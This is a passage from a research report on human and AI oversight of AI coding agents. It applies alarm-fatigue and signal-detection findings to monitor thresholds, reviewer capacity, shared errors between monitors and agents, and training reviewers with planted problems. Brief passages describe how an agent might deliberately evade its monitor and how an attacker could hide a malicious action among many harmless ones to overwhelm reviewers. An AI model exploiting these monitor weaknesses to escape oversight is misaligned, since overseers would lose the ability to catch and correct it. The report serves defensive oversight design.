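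The evidence that people review individual commands badly is strong enough to support both positions. There is much less evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on research into other tasks, such as essay writing, and they do not test their remedies on people supervising agents. The colonoscopy studies had mixed results. Anthropic has measured what its monitor blocks, but not how users' judgement changes after a year of rarely being asked to approve actions.

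They disagree less about automation than it might seem, since Mitchell and colleagues' list includes automatic checks for things that don't require judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. But deciding whether a user authorised an action often does require judgement. AmPermBench shows that auto mode can be poor at this, and when it allows an unauthorised action, no one asks the user for approval.

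Asking users earlier might help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that an agent should confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting, as well as asking about individual actions. An agent told to clean up old branches could first list the ones it plans to delete. The user would have to answer one question, using information the monitor doesn't have. Claude Code's users already say no 39% of the time at this stage.

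## Which alarm findings carry over to monitors that watch other AI systems?

Most alarm experiments used simple aids, such as an alarm on a gauge. The alarm had nothing in common with the equipment it monitored, and its quality usually stayed the same throughout a session. It gave a bare signal that people could check at a glance, and they could soon see whether it had been right. The equipment did not behave differently because it was being monitored. These conditions may all be absent when one AI model monitors another.

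### Errors the monitor shares with the agent

Language models learn from much the same text by similar methods, so an AI monitor may misunderstand the same things as the agent it watches. Smoke detectors don't have this problem, because whatever starts a fire does not also stop the detector from working. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

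Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, treating the grader's own answer as correct. Graders accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated weaker models. They also marked down stronger models for correct answers to questions that the graders had got wrong. A monitor weaker than the agent it watches could therefore miss errors that the two share and flag good work when its own answer is wrong.

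Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The study measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and it can't show that similarity caused the higher marks.

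Newer models also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where zero would mean no relationship. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

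To see what this could do to a monitor, suppose one such model does the work and another flags every answer it disagrees with. If both have an error rate of e and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that the monitor is wrong when the agent is wrong is:

e + r(1 − e) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

The monitor would miss 60% of the agent's errors, although it is right 92% of the time overall. The last row of the table shows a much weaker monitor. It is based on the study's small open-weight models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models.

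| Monitor | Agent's errors flagged | Agent's correct answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, errors independent of the agent's | 92% | 8% | 2.8 |
| 92% accurate, error correlation of 0.56 | 40% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 66% accurate, error correlation of 0.07 | 55% | 33% | 0.6 |

The weaker monitor catches more of the agent's errors because it makes different mistakes from the agent, but it also flags a third of the correct answers. A developer therefore needs a monitor that is good at the task and makes different mistakes from the agent.

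Adding more monitors helps less than it seems to, because AI models tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Their votes carried about as much information as those of two independent judges, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

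In most of these studies, though, the models all answered the same question, whereas an agent works out how to finish a task and its monitor decides whether a command is dangerous. Shared errors probably matter most when both have to interpret what the user wanted, as when Claude Code's monitor took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. They should matter less for a command that plainly wipes a disk. Anthropic measured its 89% hit rate on dangerous commands it had planted, so the rate may be lower for mistakes the agent makes itself.

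Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related problem when a model checks its own work. Models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new one. In one test, a model ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time when it scored the code in a new conversation, but only 89% to 92% of the time when it had just written the code in the same conversation. The bias was weak or absent for work by other models or people, so a test on a fixed set of examples can overstate how well a model checks its own work.

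A monitor's misses may also be concentrated in the kinds of problem it was not told to look for. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models descriptions of chest scans that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned the second finding in 8% to 53% of cases, compared with nearly every case when asked to report everything significant. A monitor told to look for destructive commands might similarly fail to report a data leak.

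Shared errors and systematic errors both make the absence of an alert less trustworthy than the monitor's test results suggest. The same amount of complacency would therefore do more harm with such a monitor than with an ordinary alarm.

### When nobody learns of the mistake

People in the alarm experiments could often tell whether an alarm was right by looking at a gauge. A person who reviews AI work may never learn that the monitor missed something, and if reviewers differ on what counts as risky, they may not agree on whether a flag was right.

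*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can judge an AI's reliability without being told the answers. In one experiment, students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from a chatbot on five of them. The chatbot was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. The table shows how many students it talked out of that answer in conversation.

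| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Without feedback, the students apparently could not use the chatbot's record at all. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students said that the always-wrong chatbot made more mistakes, yet they followed it as readily as the always-right one. Even with feedback, students who had seen the chatbot get four answers right were easily misled on the fifth.

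These percentages are weak evidence of how far a professional would trust a monitor over several months, because the chatbot was trying to persuade the students and they had only five questions. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt that trust will correct itself. In alarm studies, misses made people go back to checking for themselves, but misses can only have that effect if someone discovers them.

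The cry-wolf effect needs less outside feedback, because a reviewer who looks at a flag forms an opinion about whether it was right, though that opinion can be wrong. If the coding monitor's reviewer recognised only 53 of its 89 correct flags and dismissed the rest as harmless, the flags would seem to be right about 5% of the time instead of 8%, and the reviewer would have more reason to ignore the monitor.

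### A monitor that changes without notice

Gaube and colleagues list short release cycles and shifts in a model's performance over time among the difficulties of overseeing AI. A developer can replace the model behind a monitor overnight without changing the screen that reviewers see.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability must fall before people notice. Sixty people inspected pictures of phone screens for scratches, with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable during training. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined. For half of them to press it within 100 trials, the fall had to be about 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. For half to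 press it within 20 trials, the fall would have to be about 18 and 16 points, respectively, but these estimates are extrapolated from falls of at most 10 points.

The better aid's decline seems to have been harder to notice, but the study's fitted curves suggest a different explanation. They imply these rates for a typical participant after 100 trials.

| Actual fall in reliability | Reported a decline, aid began at 75% | Reported a decline, aid began at 90% |
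|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the weaker aid were much readier to report a decline, whether or not one had occurred. Those with the better aid were better at telling whether it had declined, but they needed more evidence before reporting it. They were probably better at telling because a 5-point fall in reliability increases the errors of a 90% reliable aid by half and those of a 75% reliable aid by only a fifth.

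These participants had an easier job than most reviewers because they knew the aid might get worse, watched for that and checked its individual verdicts. Suppose the coding monitor's hit rate falls from 89% to 79% after an update. The monitor now misses 21 dangerous actions instead of 11, but the reviewer gets 1,078 flags instead of 1,088, and overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. No one could notice this from the flags alone. If the false-alarm rate instead rose from 1% to 2%, the reviewer would get nearly twice as many flags and probably complain the same day.

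Other research suggests that trust lags behind performance. In *CRiDiT* (2026), people's trust did not change in 16 of the 25 cases in which a system got worse, and experts reacted no faster than others. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier findings that users often keep trusting a model after an update makes it worse, and that telling them about an update can help repair trust after failures.

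Model updates probably won't keep reviewers alert the way changing reliability did in the 1993 flight simulation. Reliability there changed every ten minutes, while a monitor may change slightly every few months, with no visible sign.

### Flags that come with an explanation

An AI monitor can give a fluent reason for every flag. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of students abandoned a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line hint that named the wrong answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was right. The fact-checkers who over-relied on an AI's reasoning and the analysts who adopted an agent's preferences fit the same pattern.

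A monitor's explanations for its flags may weaken the cry-wolf effect and lead reviewers to accept false flags instead of ignoring true ones. Reviewers may also rely more on a monitor that explains why it let an action through. An ordinary alarm gives no reason for staying silent, but a note such as "this only deletes temporary files" gives the reviewer a reason not to check the action.

How much the reviewer already knows probably matters. The first question students discussed was one they had been very sure about, and they accepted the chatbot's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where they had been unsure, the chatbot was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. A developer who knows the project may likewise spot a bad explanation that would convince a newcomer.

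Checking a flag also takes longer than the few clicks it took in the space capsule simulation. If an agent has worked all afternoon, a reviewer may have to read a long transcript. At 20 minutes each, the 1,088 flags would take about 363 hours. A busy reviewer might ignore flags, as the busiest participants did in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, or might accept the monitor's explanation instead of checking. No alarm study shows which is more likely, because the alarms came with no explanations.

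### An agent that reacts to the monitor

An AI agent, unlike a failing fuel pump, might change its behaviour because it is being monitored. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, raises the possibility that a capable agent could try to evade oversight after an attacker has compromised it.

If an AI system deliberately evaded its monitor, the monitor's hit rate on past cases would no longer predict its hit rate on new ones. Unflagged actions would also be least trustworthy when the danger was greatest. Alarm research is of almost no help here because experimenters decided in advance when the equipment would fail. It can show how people behave when a monitor misses something by accident, but applying its numbers to deliberate evasion would be guesswork.

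### What AI monitors can do that alarms could not

Several of these differences could help reviewers. A good monitor can quote the log line that triggered its alarm, which may let the reviewer check in seconds what would otherwise take minutes. It can also report its confidence, although on Xu and colleagues' deception questions the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its answers were correct.

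Developers can also fix some faults without building a new device. In a test of 24 scenarios, Shin added a separate AI critic with an open-ended instruction, and it restored every finding that the first model had left out. Khullar and colleagues avoided most of the self-checking bias by presenting the action in a new conversation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim suggest keeping a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. A developer could run each new version of a monitor on such a set before reviewers start using it, to catch a decline that no reviewer would notice. The set would need to include both real agent mistakes and planted ones.

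AI monitors may also outperform their reviewers by a wider margin than the aids in most alarm studies outperformed their users. On clearly dangerous commands, Claude Code's auto mode had a d′ of about 3.9 and Anthropic's testers an estimated 0.8. Under the formula for combining independent evidence, the two together could reach at most √(3.9² + 0.8²), or about 3.98, barely more than the monitor alone. With a gap this large, a slight drop in the reviewer's own performance hardly matters, and the organisation should worry more about the reviewer overruling the monitor's correct decisions. But the gap depends on the kind of problem, and users may well do better than the monitor on ambiguous requests like those in AmPermBench.

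### Which findings should transfer?

Findings that depend on arithmetic or on people's limited time are the safest to apply to AI monitors. The exact sizes of the effects are much less certain.

| Finding from alarm research | Should it apply to AI monitors? |
|---|---|
| Most flags are false when problems are rare | Yes, because it follows from the base rate |
| People check less when they are busy | Very likely, especially where checking means reading a transcript |
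| Many false alarms make people respond less | Likely where reviewers can see that flags are false, but persuasive explanations may weaken the effect |
| People check less behind a reliable monitor | Likely, and shared errors could make it more harmful |
| Misses make people start checking again | Only if someone discovers the misses |
| An aid below about 70% reliability makes people worse | The figure is a guess even for alarms, and is meaningless for very rare problems |

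The cry-wolf and complacency findings are strong enough to justify designing against both problems now. But developers can't use the alarm studies to predict how many flags reviewers will ignore or how long reviewers will keep checking unflagged work. Estimating either requires studies of people working with AI monitors, in which problems are as rare as in real use and the monitor's explanations are as persuasive as they normally are.

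## How many cases should a monitor send to a person?

Every developer of a monitor has to choose a flagging threshold, even though nobody can yet predict how many flags a reviewer of AI agents will ignore. Signal detection theory has had a formula for the best threshold since 1954, which depends only on the base rate and the harm done by each kind of mistake. The formula does not account for the reviewer's time or tiredness.

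### The textbook answer

Suppose a monitor examines one action by an AI agent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a dangerous action would look like this than a harmless one would. If p is the base rate, the odds of danger are p to 1 − p before the monitor looks, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. The monitor should flag the action if the chance that it is dangerous, times the cost of a miss, is greater than the chance that it is harmless, times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this gives:

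likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The term (1 − p)/p is the odds against a problem before anyone looks, so rarer problems require stronger evidence. The cost term reduces the evidence needed when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox and give a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. They thought few people who make such decisions knew of it.

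The National Academies give a medical example in which 10% of the people screened have a disease. A false alarm shortens life by 0.05 years on average, because it can lead to risky surgery, while finding the disease adds 0.5 years. The likelihood ratio needed to justify acting is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9, so doctors should act even on evidence that is slightly more typical of healthy people than of sick people.

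One in 1,000 of the coding agent's actions is dangerous, so (1 − p)/p is 999. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any action with a likelihood ratio above 9.99. In the next table, only the harm done by a miss changes. The example monitor's d′ stays at 3.55, and each flag takes three minutes to check.

| Harm of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Dangerous actions flagged, of 100 | All flags, from 100,000 actions | Time to check them |
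|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 43 | 53 | 3 hours |
| 10 times | 100 | 68 | 175 | 9 hours |
| 100 times | 10 | 87 | 853 | 43 hours |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 96 | 3,877 | 194 hours |
| 10,000 times | 0.1 | 99 | 13,050 | 650 hours |
| 100,000 times | 0.01 | 99.9 | 31,600 | 1,580 hours |

The original monitor, with its 89% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate, has the right threshold if a miss does about 140 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes three minutes of work, a miss would then be as bad as losing about seven hours of work. Losing a production database would be far worse. If it were as bad as losing 5,000 hours, the threshold given by the formula would flag almost a third of the agent's actions, including many that look much more like harmless actions than dangerous ones. With the threshold in the last row, the monitor raises over 18,000 more flags than with the one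 in the row above, and catches less than one more dangerous action.

As Wickens and Colcombe note, designers usually set alarms to go off easily because they assume that misses cost more than false alarms.

People set thresholds badly when they do it by feel. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students adjust an alarm for faulty products. The students knew the base rate and what each mistake would cost them. In some batches a miss cost 2.4 times as much as a false alarm, and in others the reverse. The students should have demanded almost six times as much evidence when false alarms cost more, but on average they demanded only about 1.6 times as much. Showing them how often an alarm, or its absence, would be right brought their response to the base rate close to ideal, but did not make them respond more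 to the costs. A developer who asks reviewers to adjust a monitor should therefore at least calculate a starting point for them.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

The formula counts every flagged problem as solved, but the reviewer still has to recognise each problem, which gets harder as the number of flags grows. At three minutes each, the 1,088 flags in the opening example would take about 54 hours to review.

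Suppose the 100,000 actions are one week's work by a company's agents, and the company has one reviewer who works 40 hours a week, enough time to check 800 flags. If the reviewer catches every dangerous action among those 800 and approves the rest unread, they will stop about 65 of the 89 dangerous actions that the monitor flagged. With the formula's threshold for misses that are 100 times as harmful, they would stop about 82. Above that level, following the formula would cause more misses as the harm from each miss rises: the reviewer would stop about 20 dangerous actions with the threshold for 1,000 times and about six with the threshold for 10,000 times.

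*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who, unlike this one, gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews passes a set capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach this minimum after 65 reviews.

Turan used a monitor made up of a language model and fixed rules to score 125 coding-agent actions for risk, then varied how many went to a simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions could get through because the monitor never escalated them or because the reviewer was tired and approved them.

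| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than the best policy at every capacity, even though the calculation puts no price on the reviewer's time.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the simulation's result follows from that assumption. The percentages don't carry over to ordinary work either. In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval, so a perfect monitor would have escalated 66% of the set. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session and did worse later. The case for limiting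 flags is still strong, because a reviewer with fixed hours can check only so many, even without fatigue.

In the model, an attacker could also exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer can check 25 actions. If the monitor escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack always fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, but adding more then raises its chance of success to the same maximum of about 80%.

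Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who gets tired to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Learning to defer is a field that trains AI systems to decide which cases to hand to an expert. Earlier methods assumed that the expert performed equally well all day. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the experts' accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then declined. On one set of images, accuracy peaked between 80% and 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%.

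Their system counts the cases it has already handed over, so it can deal with a hard case itself when the expert is probably tired. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods whatever share of cases went to the expert. But the researchers trained and tested it on experts who followed the same general curve, so the results show that a system can make good use of such a decline where one exists, not how quickly real reviewers tire.

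Practical advice for engineers also favours being selective. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends putting review where it can change the outcome.

### People disagree about what is risky

The formula assumes that everyone agrees on which actions are problems. To test this, Turan had a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-strict AI persona label the 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious and strict personas mostly agreed (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), but the pragmatic persona agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47).

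These were personas, not people, and Turan had told them to have different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Human reviewers might agree more or less. Turan also scored the monitor against one person's judgements, which the majority of the personas matched only 74% of the time.

The example still shows how much a definition can matter. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If each persona's labels set the base rate, (1 − p)/p would be 2.3 for the pragmatic persona and 0.56 for the cautious one. The pragmatic persona's monitor would then need about four times as much evidence as the cautious one's before flagging an action, even if the personas agreed on how bad each kind of mistake is, which they probably would not.

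If an organisation leaves this to individual reviewers, two people reviewing cases from the same monitor could form quite different views of how reliable it is. Written examples of what the monitor should flag would help.

### Slowing the agents down

A developer with too many flags has alternatives to raising the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. If the load exceeds this limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can watch for problems by tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour and how long the reviewer spends on each.

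The question then becomes how much work the agents should do instead of how many actions to flag. In the example, the reviewer with 40 hours could check every flag from the original monitor if the agents took about 73,500 actions a week instead of 100,000. The company would lose about a quarter of the agents' output but would not have to accept more misses per action.

Waiting for a person's answer can also hold up work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that can put questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time, so one agent's question may delay another's.

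In this model, whether an agent should ask depends on more than how uncertain it is. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. No method that considers each task separately when ranking the questions always gives the best order. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and penalize that delay. Across 864 simulated cases, the average cost of this method was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

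The person in this model is slow but always right. Turan's model allows for reviewer mistakes but doesn't count the reviewer's time. Real reviewers are both slow and fallible, so each model probably understates the harm of an unnecessary escalation.

A threshold could also change with the reviewer's workload. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for sailors who watch for cyberattacks on a submarine while also tracking nearby ships. The submarine's instruments would show how busy the crew is, and the system would hold minor alerts during a torpedo attack, for instance. It would also flag more when the submarine opens a communications link, because an intrusion is more likely then.

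The proposal is untested. The crew may be busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage, so workload and exposure to attack are estimated separately, and high exposure can lower the threshold even when the crew is busy. A monitor for a coding agent might similarly hold back flags about untidy edits while a developer is dealing with an outage, but still interrupt them for a command that touches the production database.

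### Flags that show how likely a problem is

The reviewer with 40 hours would do much better by checking the most suspicious flags first. The top 800 flags would contain about 86 of the 100 dangerous actions, no matter how many less suspicious flags the monitor also sent. To do this, the reviewer needs to see how suspicious each flag is. Many monitors already calculate a score but report only a yes or no.

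In human factors research, a likelihood alarm is one that shows how likely it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They concluded that these alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily demand more of it. But the study had only four participants, and likelihood alarms worked better than plain alarms only when workload was high.

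In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarms in a larger experiment. Their 44 students did arithmetic while deciding which containers in a simulated chemical plant needed repair. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The three alarms had the same d′ and each raised 68 alerts, but they sorted them into one, two or three levels. The students could not check an alert before responding.

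| Alarm | Level of alert | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Stronger warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels | Weaker warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with more levels made significantly fewer wrong decisions. Assuming they chose at random within each level, their responses work out to about 35 wrong decisions with one level, 22 with two and 18 with three. They made fewer needless repairs, but the number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the weaker warnings, where it did less harm. But those 34 warnings included about six real faults, and the students ignored nearly all of them. That was sensible here because a miss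 and a needless repair counted equally against them, but it would be a bad habit for someone guarding a production database, where a miss can be much worse than a false alarm.

When people can check alerts, likelihood alarms have a different benefit: they can save time. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, people with a plain alarm checked 92% of its alerts. People with a two-level alarm checked the same share of its lower-level warnings but only 37% of its top-level alarms, and acted on most of the rest immediately. Both groups were equally accurate, but those with the two-level alarm got more of their other work done. Reviewers of AI agents can usually check a flag, so graded flags may save them time more than they improve accuracy.

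The students with three levels had in effect ignored the weaker warnings, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. Their laboratory later tested this with 60 students, who again could not check the alerts. The strict alarm flagged only what the three-level alarm would have put in its top two levels, so by itself it missed more faults than any of the other alarms. Yet the students who used it missed the fewest faults, because they trusted its alarms and acted on them.

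A strict alarm has less of an advantage where reviewers can check flags and a single miss could be a disaster. A developer could then interrupt the reviewer only for the most suspicious actions and put the rest in a list, ranked by score, for the reviewer to work through as time allows. The reviewer may never check the flags near the bottom of the list, but those flags won't take time away from the ones at the top.

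## Can training, planted tests or review rules keep people alert?

Limiting and grading flags controls what reaches the reviewer, but someone still has to look at each case properly. Researchers have tried several ways of getting people to do this, mostly with students and pilots. In one experiment from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. A good remedy would help people catch the events the aid misses without losing its benefit on the rest.

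### Seeing the aid fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether seeing an aid fail makes people more careful than hearing that it might. The researchers trained 24 engineering students on the space capsule simulation and later excluded one. They told all the students that the aid could fail and to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure those students knew about the misses. All the students then worked through 14 more faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

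| | Told that the aid could fail | Told, and saw it miss two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Students who had seen the aid fail watched the system more closely and were much better at catching the first miss. The other group had caught up by the second miss, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Failure training may therefore work mainly by letting people first experience a failure where it does no damage. That could matter more for reviewers of AI agents than for capsule operators. A missed fault in the capsule eventually pushes the system out of its safe range, but a dangerous command that the monitor missed may never be discovered.

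The training did not reduce the other kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to learn to distrust only what they saw go wrong. A company training reviewers for an AI monitor would need to show them both dangerous actions that the monitor missed and harmless ones that it flagged with a convincing explanation.

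The groups were very small, and because the test followed the training on the same day, the experiment can't show how long the lesson lasts. It may not last long. Several programmers who worked with a coding agent told Dissanayake and colleagues that they had checked later tasks more carefully after a failure, and one had begun to suspect a trap, but the researchers judged the effect short-lived.

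Trainers also have to exaggerate how often the aid fails. The capsule aid missed one fault in five during training. Only about one in 9,000 of the coding monitor's unflagged actions is dangerous, so a trainee who saw a realistic mix of actions would probably never see a failure. If reviewers then work for months without seeing another failure, they may reasonably conclude that the training was misleading.

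Simply telling people about failures is easier, but it works less well. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of instruction. The first group learned that they could check the aid's directions against their instruments, and the second that they must. The third also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, which two kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the explanation of the errors made a clear difference, and none of the instructions helped students notice events that the aid failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to every message had no effect on either kind of error.

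Awareness of real incidents doesn't seem to make developers careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which surveyed 203 users of coding agents, found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. They may have used agents more, and so heard of more incidents and grown more tired of approval prompts. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

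### Planting problems for people to find

People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear, which is called the low-prevalence effect. To counter it, airports use software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught the fake. Screeners therefore see weapons and bombs on screen much more often than passengers carry them.

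A 2007 paper by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, helps explain why this might work. In its experiments, people missed rare targets because they demanded more evidence before reporting one, not because they had become worse at telling targets from other objects. Several attempts to change that standard failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People then kept a sensible standard during the next stretch, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

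Planted tests could help reviewers catch more real problems. The ideal reviewer from the earlier table, with a d′ of 3, misses 79 of the 100 dangerous actions among 100,000. Suppose the organisation adds 909 planted ones, so that one action in 100 is a problem. If the reviewer can't tell planted problems from real ones and wants to catch both, they will miss only 51 of the 100 real ones. They will also raise about 113 more false alarms and spend time on the planted actions.

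Planting problems works only if the reviewer minds missing them. It doesn't make real problems more common, so a reviewer who cared only about those would have no reason to change their standard. Feedback, or a supervisor who sees the results, gives them a reason. At this scale, 90% of the problems in the queue are tests, so a reviewer who finds a real one may assume it is another test. Short practice sessions with recorded cases, as in Wolfe's experiments, would avoid this because the live queue would contain only real actions.

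Planted problems can also measure how well people are reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence that someone is reviewing poorly. If a reviewer catches eight of ten planted problems, their true hit rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range is still 71% to 87%, and planting 100 problems at one per working day takes about 20 weeks. An organisation can learn much sooner how its reviewers perform as a group.

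Anthropic planted its dangerous commands to measure its testers, not to keep them alert. Reviewers who can spot such obvious dangers might still approve a command that deletes a colleague's files, so an organisation needs to plant the kinds of problem its monitor is likely to miss.

### Taking the automation away for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried briefly handing the job back to people. Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions while automation handled the engine instruments. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the instruments for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. A third group never did. All three groups were bad at detecting the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. After the ten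 minutes, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

People who run a system by hand have to look at its instruments, and may keep the habit for a while afterwards. The break in routine may also have refreshed the participants. The experiment followed them for less than an hour after the manual period, so an organisation copying it would have to guess how often to repeat manual control.

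For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to hide the monitor's flags for ten minutes and have the reviewer judge every action. At two minutes per action, the reviewer would judge five, and there is about a 99.5% chance that none would be dangerous. Failures in the flight simulation were frequent enough for people to practise finding them, but a reviewer would mostly practise approving harmless commands. Adding planted problems would fix this. The monitor should also keep running in the background so that it can block a dangerous action that the reviewer approves.

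Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which may help preserve skills even if it doesn't improve attention. But the organisation has to accept slower work during practice sessions, and managers may be tempted to cancel them when a deadline approaches.

### Asking for a judgement first

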